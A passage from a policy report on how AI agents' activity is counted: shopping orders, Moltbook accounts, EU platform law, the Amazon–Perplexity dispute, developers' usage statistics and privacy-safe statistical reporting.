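Agents' share of spending can exceed their share of orders because their orders tend to be larger. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports an average of $218 for orders placed by agents and $98 for direct purchases. At those averages, agents that placed one order in 6,150 would account for about one dollar in 2,800, fairly close to Stripe's one in 2,000.

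Forter also found 197 times as many agent orders in Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. Agent orders could still be a tiny share of the total, because they started from almost nothing. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reports that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, says its agent traffic rose 100-fold. Growth rates like these can't be used to estimate the amount of agent activity unless the company also publishes the starting number.

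Agents browse far more than they buy, so their share of visits could be much higher than their share of orders. During the 2025 Black Friday weekend, HUMAN Security found that 83.3% of agent activity was on product and search pages and just over 2% was attempts to pay or check out. Robinhood's agents presumably also make many requests for each trade.

| Source | What it counts | Coverage | What the company sells |
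|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | People arriving through links from AI services | US retail sites | Marketing and analytics software |
| Salesforce | Sales it attributes to AI | Not limited to agents' orders | Shopping agents for retailers |
| Stripe | Orders placed by agents | Payments it handles | Payments, including for AI assistants |
| Forter | Orders completed by agents | Merchants on its network | Fraud prevention |
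| Arkose Labs | Agent sessions it detected | Its customers in banking, gaming, technology and travel | Bot detection |
| HUMAN Security | Agent interactions it verified | Its own clients | Bot detection |

Most of these companies benefit if retailers believe that agents are important or dangerous. Stripe also wants agent payments to grow, so its low figure is more credible.

Forter's data comes closest to a breakdown by fleet. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* that Meta's assistant Muse placed 51% of the agent orders on Forter's network between November 18 and 24, while Grok placed 22% and ChatGPT 18%. If a flaw led Muse to favor one seller, about half of the agent orders on the network could be affected. But Forter only began to detect Muse on September 21, almost two weeks after its launch, so it missed the earliest orders. Any count based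 on detection will probably pick up new agents late.

### How many owners were behind Moltbook?

Counting is harder on a social network, where accounts are free and there may be no payment to check. The security company Wiz, which found the database of the social network Moltbook exposed in early 2026, reported that the site had 1.5 million registered agents and only about 17,000 known human owners. The average was 88 agents per owner, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

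Moltbook set no limit on the rate of registration, so anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. It also didn't check that an "agent" was an AI model, so a person could post as one by sending the site an ordinary web request. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) analyzed two months of Moltbook data but could not determine which accounts were autonomous and which a human directed or operated.

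*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the registered agents, or 12%, had ever posted or commented. That would be about 11 active agents for each of the 17,000 owners Wiz reported, although the number of owners may have grown by then. Moltbook's homepage later advertised more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Moltbook could therefore have reported a population of 17,000, 185,000, 1.5 million or 2.8 million, depending on what it counted and when.

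An average of 88 agents per owner can't show whether ownership is heavily centralized, although the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* treats the 88-to-1 ratio as a sign that it is. The average would be the same if one owner had almost 1.5 million agents and every other owner had only one.

*Form Without Function* (2026) examined 106,916 accounts on the social network X that Moltbook agents listed as their owners and found that 99.99% had exactly one agent. The two findings could both be right, because linking an agent to a human was optional. Perhaps most owners claimed one agent each, and nobody claimed the great majority of the 1.5 million. In that case, 88 is the ratio of registrations to known owners and doesn't describe how many agents a typical owner ran.

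*Form Without Function* goes too far in concluding that Moltbook had no bot farms and consisted of independent pairs of one human and one agent. X accounts are easy to get, so one person with 50 of them would look like 50 owners. The study itself classifies 71.1% of the owner accounts as ghosts, and their median number of followers was zero.

Similar names are some evidence that agents have the same owner. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looked for sets of at least three agents with the same base name, such as MoltBot_1, MoltBot_2 and MoltBot_3. These sets contained 31% of the 22,020 agents in its early sample, including 167 called "coalition_node". Some owners may have chosen the same name by chance, especially an obvious one like "Gpt", which 125 agents shared. The method would also miss a fleet whose owner hid it by giving the agents different names.

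Even a perfect count of owners can mislead if some have far more agents than others. Suppose a site has 1,000 equally active agents. One person owns 500, and 500 other people own one each. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each owner's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same concentration:

1 / (0.5² + 500 × 0.001²) ≈ 4

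The site has 1,000 agents and 501 owners, but by this measure it is as concentrated as a site with four equal owners. If the agents voted, the largest owner would need only one other vote to win. A platform should therefore publish a concentration ratio as well as a count of owners, as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission does for futures.

Public blockchains already make such a calculation possible. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (2026) studied a registry in which every agent belongs to a wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 12.1% on BSC, another blockchain. But a person can create as many wallets as they like, so ownership may be more concentrated than these figures suggest.

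### What European law requires platforms to publish

The European Union's main law on platform transparency, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires little information about automated accounts. At least every six months, online platforms must publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU. The law's preamble lets them leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking of people, but they don't have to publish how many they left out. If a platform reported 50 million users, readers couldn't tell whether it had removed 5 million bots or still included them in the count.

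Platforms must also report on content moderation, including their use of automated tools. These tools are the platform's own software, not its users' agents. The reports may include the number of fake accounts the platform removed, but that number can rise because there are more fake accounts or because the platform got better at finding them.

The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services affects risks such as election manipulation. They must also give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks. Researchers could use the data to estimate how much AI agents post. This is probably the best way to get such a figure under the law, but it would produce individual studies rather than a regular series. The law doesn't require platforms to label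 accounts that AI agents run or to publish how many there are.

### Must an agent declare itself?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting in court over a shopping agent that didn't identify itself to Amazon. The agent, an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The user's own browser then sends the requests to Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

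Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI assistant in November 2025 under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that Amazon's complaints included the assistant's failure to identify itself as an AI agent. A district court barred the assistant from Amazon on March 9, 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. The appeals court reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, is the one accessing Amazon. In September, it rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

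The court limited its ruling to the anti-hacking law and to an assistant that works through the user's browser, so the ruling doesn't give agents a general right to stay anonymous. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against users. Ropes & Gray suggests that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers.

Amazon has a reasonable case for wanting to know which traffic comes from AI agents. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon argued that it has to filter out AI-generated traffic before charging advertisers, who pay to reach people. But Amazon could also use this information to keep out a competitor's shopping service. The appeals court thought a ban would reduce consumer choice. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute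 had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

In his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman says that if every site can set legally binding conditions on access, people may break the law by accident while doing ordinary things online. But he also says that site owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic, and that Amazon had made its wishes clear.

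The dispute shows how the wrong incentives can make labels unreliable for counting agents. An agent that identifies itself to a shop may lose access, whereas a large trader that registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission can keep trading. The agents most likely to declare themselves are those that sites already welcome, so a total based on labels will be too low and unrepresentative. The proposed AI AGENT Act is meant to fix this by guaranteeing registered agents access to large platforms. A more modest rule could let sites limit how fast declared agents make requests but forbid sites to turn them away merely for being agents.

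### No clearing firm for the web

The web has no equivalent of the separate records from clearing firms and exchanges that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission uses to check its reports. Payment records come closest, since the shop and the payment processor each record a purchase, and a regulator could compare the two for agents' orders. But Stripe has records only of the payments it processes, and nobody outside a social network has a second record of its posts and votes.

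A bigger problem is that identities are easy to create, so an owner could stay below any reporting threshold by spreading agents over many accounts. The large-trader rule for US stocks forbids this kind of splitting, and brokers can help catch it because they have to check their customers' identities. A platform that asks only for an email address has no reliable way to tell which accounts belong to the same owner.

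A platform can still measure the total activity of the agents using it without knowing who owns them. It should report verified agents, agents it detected in other ways, and unidentified traffic separately, and estimate how many agents are in the unidentified traffic. Treating all of that traffic as human would hide most agents, if Arkose Labs' figures are typical. Someone would also have to combine the totals from different platforms, and could easily count the same agent more than once if it used several platforms. Adding up orders or posts avoids this, because each happens on only one platform.

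### Counting owners without naming them

To add up activity by owner, a platform has to know which agents have the same owner. Making every owner prove their identity would solve this but would seriously reduce privacy. An agent may visit a clinic's website, a union's forum and a divorce lawyer's booking page in one afternoon. If it carried its owner's name or a permanent number, the sites could combine their records and learn things the owner had told none of them.

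Anonymous credentials offer a way around part of this problem. An issuer, such as a bank or a government office, checks a person's identity once and signs a digital credential tied to a secret number that only the person's software knows. At each platform, the software computes a pseudonym:

pseudonym = hash(secret number, platform's name)

It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the secret number belongs to a valid credential without revealing the number. If Dana runs 50 agents on one platform, all 50 share a pseudonym. The platform can add up their posts or limit each person to five agents without learning Dana's name. Dana's agents have a different pseudonym on another platform, and the two platforms can't link the two pseudonyms.

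Web Bot Auth doesn't provide this, since Meunier and Major leave anonymous authentication outside its scope. The two could work together, with a Web Bot Auth signature identifying the service and an anonymous credential distinguishing its users.

The protection against tracking also prevents anyone from totaling a person's activity across platforms. If Dana's agents write 400 posts on one platform and 600 on another, nobody can tell that one person is behind all 1,000. A regulator could require a second pseudonym that stays the same across platforms and that only the regulator can read. But the regulator would then have a record of what each person's agents do across the web, which the credentials are meant to prevent. Removing the names wouldn't be enough, because a few known actions could reveal whose record it was, just as a few known trades could in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

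One compromise is to change the shared pseudonym every week by including the week's number in the calculation. The regulator could still find that ten people were behind 40% of this week's posts about an election. It would have much more trouble following any of them for a year, but it would also miss someone who built up influence slowly.

Credentials also have practical weaknesses. People can lend or sell them, and someone with credentials from two issuers could appear as two people unless the issuers compare records. People without the required documents might be unable to use agents at all. A platform could reduce that harm by asking for credentials only from owners who want to run more than a few agents, but owners could then hide a large fleet behind many small accounts.

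These drawbacks are worth accepting where one person's hidden fleet could do serious damage, as in voting, product reviews or political campaigning, but they are harder to justify for ordinary shopping. Credentials also don't show when unrelated people's agents run on the same model. To detect that, a platform would need the model's name, which reveals much less about a person than a pseudonym does.

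## Usage statistics published by AI developers

The developer of an agent's model can often see more of the agent's activity than any one website or service the agent uses. If an agent books a flight, posts on a forum and sells shares, the airline, the forum and the broker each see only one of these actions, while the developer may have processed the requests behind all three. Anthropic and OpenAI publish statistics from records of such requests, but mostly as percentages and growth rates, which don't show how much agents do in total.

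### How Clio summarizes conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use its Claude models for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process. Suppose 2,000 people ask Claude whether to sell their shares after a company issues a profit warning:

1. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. A message from someone who needs money for surgery might become "user asks whether to sell a stock after bad news".
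2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. The 2,000 conversations would probably end up together even if everyone used different words.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
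5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
6. Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings, such as personal finance, so that analysts can compare their sizes.

Running the process on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test, the process sorted 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations into the right broad categories. Real agent records are likely to be harder to sort, because they can contain hours of work on several tasks.

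An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters, but an attacker who tries harder than the auditors might still find some. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from cluster summaries, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep.

Clio, Anthropic's system for analyzing how people use Claude, discards clusters of activity that come from too few accounts. This minimum protects privacy but can hide a fleet of agents. If one company ran 10,000 agents from a single account, Clio would discard a cluster that contained only their work, whereas a cluster from 2,000 unrelated accounts would easily meet the minimum. The SEC's large-trader rule has the opposite limitation, because it identifies individual traders with high volume but can miss many small traders whose combined volume is just as high.

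Anthropic removes the minimum cluster sizes when it uses Clio to look for abuse, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. Some abusers had varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text. Clio could therefore group trading agents with similar but differently worded instructions, which isn't possible by comparing hashed prompts.

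The published descriptions might still be too vague for a market regulator. A description such as "Decide whether to sell stocks after bad news" doesn't identify the company or show how many people sold. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures can hide clusters about some organizations.

### What Anthropic reports about agents

Clio's first published results excluded business customers, including everyone who used Claude through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) fills part of this gap with a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API. A tool call is a model's request to use other software, for example to run a program or send an email.

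Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The true figure is probably lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible.

Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of sampled tool calls were irreversible actions doesn't show how many such actions agents take in total, because Anthropic didn't say how many tool calls it handles altogether. At that rate, agents would take 80,000 irreversible actions a day if they made 10 million tool calls daily, and 8 million if they made 1 billion.

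Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to long jobs. An agent that edits a file 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single payment. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into one session, so it can't tell how many agents made the calls.

The study found a cluster of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades went through or were simulated. A broker or exchange would know, so a developer's figures can't replace theirs.

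Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, especially for work. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added five measures, including how much autonomy people give the model. In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling and began sorting Claude's output into more than 30 types. It made these changes because long-running agent tasks make up a growing share of use, and chat transcripts no longer give a good picture of how people use Claude.

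Continuous sampling could help detect herding. Tax-related conversations in the United States were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A similar jump in requests to sell one stock would be visible within hours to anyone with the live data. However, Anthropic releases the detailed data as monthly totals, in which a sell-off that lasted one morning would be hard to see.

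The June report also shows that the same model can act more independently in one product than in another. When people wrote a blog post or article in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median was one human prompt. Across all tasks, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy on a five-point scale, and a gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. A regulator who knew only which model an account used would miss this difference.

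### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's most detailed figures on agents are about Codex, which began as a programming tool and now does other office work too. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. They also compare Codex with ChatGPT in two ways:

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of the text generated |
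|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business customers | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Among individual users, agents make up either a tiny part of OpenAI's business or about a sixth of it, depending on which column is used. Neither column measures what agents did outside the chat window. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex's turns used an outside tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT has far more users, so a total for Codex alone could miss most of the actions that OpenAI's models take.

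The number of users also understates the number of agents. More than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point in a week. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in early June. Together, these figures imply that at least 500,000 people run small fleets, with at least 1.5 million agents among them.

Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI's staff as a preview of how other workplaces might use agents. The Next Web objects that the paper doesn't say whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use Codex, but the paper does acknowledge that staff have no usage limits and that the company strongly supports the tool. Near-universal use under those conditions is weak evidence about what other companies will do.

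OpenAI Signals, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in February, looks more like a regulator's statistical series. OpenAI plans to update it every quarter, withholds figures for small groups and adds random noise to protect privacy. But the first release covers only consumer use of ChatGPT and has no separate figures for agents. It also excludes people who have opted out of letting their data be used for training. Adding Codex would be an obvious next step, and OpenAI evidently has the data.

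### A census of agent tools

Outsiders can learn something about agents without help from developers by counting the tools that people publish for agents. Stein (2026) did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The study, *How are AI agents used?*, covers 177,436 tools published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the standard that also connects agents to Robinhood. The tools came from 19,388 "servers", software packages that usually contain several tools each.

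A language model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read information, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file or sending money. Stein estimated use from download counts, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

| | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
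| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

Software and other computing work accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers that mainly supported this work received 90% of downloads. Business, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of the tools. Most action tools supported work with moderate stakes, but finance had more tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern.

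The growth in action tools is probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain. A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has four tools for reading data and six for changing it, each installation adds four to the perception total and six to the action total, even if the agent only reads data. The most popular 1% of servers received 79% of the downloads from NPM, one of the two download sites, so classifying a few of them differently could noticeably change the results.

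Counts of which tools agents use will also become less informative as agents switch to general-purpose tools. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious use, but an agent could use a web browser to read the news or to empty a bank account.

The method's main advantage is speed. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its own app and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein compares four ways to monitor agents:

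| | Public tools | Websites, news and job ads | Surveys of regulated firms | Developers' usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives early warning | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Covers many uses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Identifies groups of users | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes uses | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cheap and available | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

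These ratings are one researcher's judgments, but they suggest that an authority could first watch public tools for a new use of agents, then ask developers how common it is, and finally survey the firms where a failure would do the most damage. The Institute has already tried the first step with the Bank of England, using the count of payment tools.

### Dependence on a few models

Provider concentration is the share of activity that depends on a few companies' models. Stein warns that a faulty update to a widely used model could affect every agent built on it, even agents in markets that normally have little connection to each other.

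Financial regulators have started to track this dependence. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, warned in 2024 about reliance on a few AI suppliers and about AI making markets move together. In October 2025, it proposed indicators for monitoring AI adoption in finance and such vulnerabilities, with particular attention to outside suppliers.

Counting firms and counting orders can lead to opposite conclusions about which AI model dominates a market. Suppose ten banks use trading agents. Eight small banks use Model X, and each places 1% of all the agents' orders. Two large banks use Model Y, and each places 46%. Model X is used by 80% of the banks but accounts for only 8% of the orders. Anyone relying on a survey of firms would wrongly identify Model X as the main risk to the market.

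A regulator would also need to know what the model does at each bank and how quickly the bank could replace it. Losing a model that manages risk during a crash could be dangerous even if it handles very few requests, while losing one that drafts emails is an inconvenience.

For agents in finance, Stein suggests tracking their share of transactions, concentration in particular markets or time periods, how closely their actions correlate, and early signs of stress. These measures would reveal more about herding than a list of suppliers would, but no developer could calculate them alone. Anthropic's API figures don't even cover all use of Claude, because they leave out customers who access it through another company's cloud service.

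### Gaps in the published figures

Developers decide what to publish, and they have commercial reasons to be selective. Tamkin and colleagues say that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data because rivals could learn about their customers. Companies also have more reason to report rapid growth in users, which is good publicity, than a rise in irreversible actions. They are not obliged to keep publishing a figure after it starts to look bad.

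The categories also differ. Stein's study puts several sources side by side, and their estimates of how much agents and other AI systems are used for computing work range from less than a third to nearly all:

| Source | What it counts | Share for computing work |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet browser | Queries | 30% |
| Anthropic's API | Requests to Claude | 52% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models | Text processed | 58% |
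| Public agent tools | Downloads | 92% |

Some of the variation reflects real differences between customers, and some comes from the unit of measurement. Even one company's reports can be hard to compare. Anthropic's study of autonomy counts tool calls, its Economic Index mostly counts conversations, and another of its reports covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

The figures also omit some activity because of customers' contracts. Anthropic excludes some organizations with "zero retention" agreements even from its searches for abuse. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want such agreements, so the figures may be least complete for the customers whose agents could do the most harm.

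The use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder still to count. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that if a cloud company hosts the model, it may still process the usage data. If people run the model on their own hardware, the records are scattered among them. The total reported by big developers could therefore fall as users switch to open-weight models, even if agents are doing more overall.

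### Should governments require the data?

Stein and colleagues propose that governments ask AI companies for figures such as total usage, usage by industry and region, and how often AI applications use tools. Governments could start with voluntary requests, but the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to cooperate. They cite the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. That office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, an arrangement that could be a model for regular reports from AI developers.

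Cost seems a fairly weak objection to aggregate reporting by large developers. At Clio's 2024 prices, classifying a million conversations would cost about $500. Agents' records are longer, and staff and legal review would cost more than the computing, but Anthropic and OpenAI already do much of this work for their own reports.

The privacy objection depends on what the government receives. A developer could classify the records itself and send only totals, so officials would never see a user's messages. The risk grows as the categories get narrower, because a total for "questions about a rare disease in one small town" might reveal something about a particular person, while a total for "medical questions in Europe" would not.

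Stein and colleagues also worry about disclosing information that could help criminals and about the quality of industry-funded monitoring. The first concern applies more to detailed accounts of misuse than to totals. The second is serious here because developers would use their own models to classify their own customers' activity. A regulator could test the accuracy of this classification by giving every developer the same set of synthetic records, for which the regulator knows the correct answers, and publishing the error rates.

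Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. A breakdown by industry could show competitors where demand is growing. Governments could keep each company's report confidential and publish only the totals, as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission does with traders' positions. But if only two or three developers supplied nearly all the agents in an industry, the total would reveal too much about each of them. Requiring each published total to cover a minimum number of companies would prevent this, but it would also withhold the totals for industries where the supply of agents is most concentrated, which the public has the most reason to want.

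Pooling the reports would also require common definitions. If an agent plans a purchase with one company's model and completes it with another's, both developers might count the purchase. Developers could avoid this by reporting the number of requests their models receive and leaving brokers and shops to count completed transactions.

Current laws on AI developers don't require usage totals. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Stein and colleagues point to reporting duties in two articles of the EU's AI Act, Article 72 on monitoring systems after release and Article 73 on serious incidents. Article 72 covers whether high-risk systems continue to meet the Act's requirements, not how much people use them.

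The EU law comes closest to a usage count in its criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". One criterion is a model's reach, which the law presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That test counts customers, so a business with 10,000 agents would count the same as a business with one.

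## The cases compared, with a specimen report on AI agents

The existing systems differ in whom they cover, how quickly the data arrives and who gets to see it:

| System | What it counts | Who reports | Threshold | Who sees the data | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of Traders | Futures positions | Clearing firms | Varies by commodity | Regulator sees names, public sees totals | Three days, soon two | Rivals may guess positions in small categories |
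| Large-trader rule (US stocks) | Trades | Traders register, brokers keep records | $20 million or 2 million shares a day, or ten times that a month | Regulator | Next morning, on request | Brokers' record systems |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Every stock and options order | Brokers and exchanges | None | Regulators | Two days, or six for corrected data | $156 million budget for 2026 |
| Form 13F | Stock holdings | Investment managers | $100 million | Public, by name | Up to 45 days after the quarter | Rivals can study managers' ideas |
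| EU short-selling rules | Short positions | Investors | 0.1% of a company to the regulator, 0.5% to the public | Public, by name | Next trading day | Some informed short sellers hold back |
| UK short-selling totals | Short positions | Investors | 0.2% of a company | Regulator sees names, public sees totals | Two working days | A total can expose a lone investor |
| India's algorithm labels | Algorithmic orders | Brokers | None for a label, 10 orders a second for homemade programs to register | Exchange | None | Approval for every change |
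| Robinhood's figures | Agent accounts, their money and "transactions" | Robinhood, by choice | None | Public sees occasional totals | Irregular | Low, but the definitions are unclear |
| Signed web requests | Requests from agents that sign | Agent services, by choice | None | The website | None | Sites may block agents that identify themselves |
| AI developers' statistics | Conversations, users or tool calls | Developers, by choice | Minimum group sizes | Developer sees records, public sees mostly percentages | Weeks or months | Possible leaks about users |

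A system's ability to detect many small agents acting together depends largely on whether it has a size threshold. The large-trader rule has one and misses them, while the audit trail includes all their orders.

No system combines complete trading records with reliable information about the AI models behind them. The audit trail doesn't identify the models, and AI developers, who do know them, can't tell which orders went through. The systems designed specifically for agents are also voluntary. Unlike clearing firms, which must report to the CFTC, Robinhood could stop publishing its figures at any time.

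### A week of agent orders

Suppose brokers had to mark every order from an AI agent and record which model made the decision. A weekly report on one market, such as shares in small US companies, might begin like this:

| Invented report for one week | |
|---|---|
| Orders from AI agents | 180,000 |
| Share of all orders in the market | 3% |
| Owners of those agents | 40,000 |
| Top four owners' share of agent orders | 9% |
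| Top two models' share of agent orders | 83% |

Concentration looks low by owner but high by model. The top four owners together placed about 16,200 orders. If the largest owner placed 5,400 of these and went bankrupt or tried to manipulate prices, only 3% of agent orders would be directly involved.

The model figure is more relevant to failures that affect many owners at once, such as an outage, a faulty update or a news story that the model misreads. Suppose Model X accounts for 52% of the orders and Model Y for 31%. An outage of Model X could stop 93,600 orders a week from owners who have nothing else in common.

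The opposite pattern would be just as easy to misread. If one firm placed 60% of the orders and divided them evenly among ten models, the market would look diverse by model, even though one person at that firm could tell all of its agents to sell.

A high share for two models doesn't prove that their agents act alike. Agents may also act alike when the share is low, because capable models from different companies can behave similarly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* distinguishes similar behavior that comes from belonging to the same model family from similar behavior that comes from common circumstances, such as reading the same news. Using more model families reduces only the first kind.

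In the study's simulations, 100% of the models' orders pushed the price toward the asset's true value when the commentary was harmless, but only 42% to 68% did when it was misleading. All three models traded worse, so a mixture of them would have given little protection.

The report should therefore also measure how similarly agents trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes calculating the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny herding measure, named after three economists, on trades from live competitions between agents. It can be written as:

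herding = |share of buyers in this stock − share of buyers in the whole market| − gap expected by chance

Suppose half of the owners whose agents trade are buyers across the whole market, but 640 of the 1,000 owners trading one stock are buyers. The gap is 14 percentage points. Among 1,000 independent owners, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.3 points, so the herding measure is about 12.7 points. Among ten owners, chance would produce an average gap of about 12 points, so a 14-point gap would be almost no evidence of herding.

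A regulator could calculate this for each stock and each model, although a high value wouldn't show the cause.

### Recovering a figure that the report leaves out

A breakdown by type of owner would make the report more useful but could expose individual owners. Suppose the regulator withholds any category with fewer than five owners:

| Type of owner | Owners | Agent orders |
|---|---|---|
| People using a broker's agent | 31,200 | 96,000 |
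| People connecting their own agent | 8,736 | 61,000 |
| Investment firms | 60 | 20,000 |
| Family offices | Withheld | Withheld |
| Total | 40,000 | 180,000 |

Family offices manage the money of wealthy families. Anyone can work out how many orders their agents placed:

180,000 − 96,000 − 61,000 − 20,000 = 3,000

The same subtraction shows that there are four family offices. If one of them placed 950 orders, it can work out that the other three together placed 2,050.

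The next week, a fifth family office starts using agents. The category now meets the minimum count, so the report includes its total of 3,940 orders. If the original four traded about as much as before, the newcomer placed around 940. A competitor who had heard which office was trying out agents would know whose orders those were.

This technique is called differencing. OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, describes it as "perhaps the simplest possible attack on an individual's private data". It can do serious harm outside finance. Desfontaines describes research showing that someone could identify transgender people by comparing successive releases of badly protected population statistics and looking for records in which the gender had changed.

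A count of owners is also a poor test when one owner dominates. Suppose ten owners placed 3,000 orders in a category, with one placing 2,000 and another 900. The second-largest owner can subtract its own 900 orders from the total and conclude that the largest placed at most 2,100, which is only 5% too high.

Some statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to prevent this. Cox (2009), in *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack*, explains that an agency withholds a figure if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contribution to within *p* percent. If *p* is 20, the agency would withhold this category even though it has ten owners. Cox advises keeping the value of *p* secret because it can help an attacker narrow down the withheld figures.

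### Withholding a second figure

To stop readers from finding the family offices' figure by subtraction, the regulator has to withhold another category's figure. Statisticians call this complementary suppression. If the regulator also withholds the investment firms' figure, readers learn only that the two categories placed 23,000 orders between them.

This protects the four family offices but removes a useful figure about 60 investment firms. Other parts of the report can weaken the protection. The top four owners placed about 16,200 orders, so a reader who knows that all four are investment firms can work out that family offices placed no more than about 6,800.

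The protection should also continue for some time after a category reaches the minimum. If the regulator published both categories as soon as the fifth family office appeared, readers could estimate the newcomer's orders by comparing the categories' new combined total with the previous week's 23,000. This estimate would be rougher, because the 60 investment firms' trading would have changed too, but it could still be informative.

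More detailed tables are harder to protect. Cox gives an example that appears safe because every row and column with a withheld figure has at least two. The five withheld figures in the top two rows add up to 19. Four of them are the only withheld figures in the second and third columns, and those four add up to 18, so the fifth must be 1. A program can search for weaknesses like this, but checking by hand is unreliable.

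Complementary suppression can remove much of the information in a dataset. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million figures in the main US census of jobs and wages by industry and county. States can also publish their own figures from the same data, and combining two releases could reveal information that each withholds.

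A report on agents would face the same danger from brokers. If Robinhood published its customers' agent orders by type of owner, readers could subtract them from the regulator's totals, and the remaining orders might belong to only a few owners at other brokers. The regulator and the brokers would therefore need to coordinate what they publish.

### Adding random noise

Differential privacy takes a different approach. The regulator publishes every figure but adds enough random noise to hide whether any particular owner is in the data. Charest and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy and its Application to Survey Data*, give the formal condition. For any possible published result, it requires:

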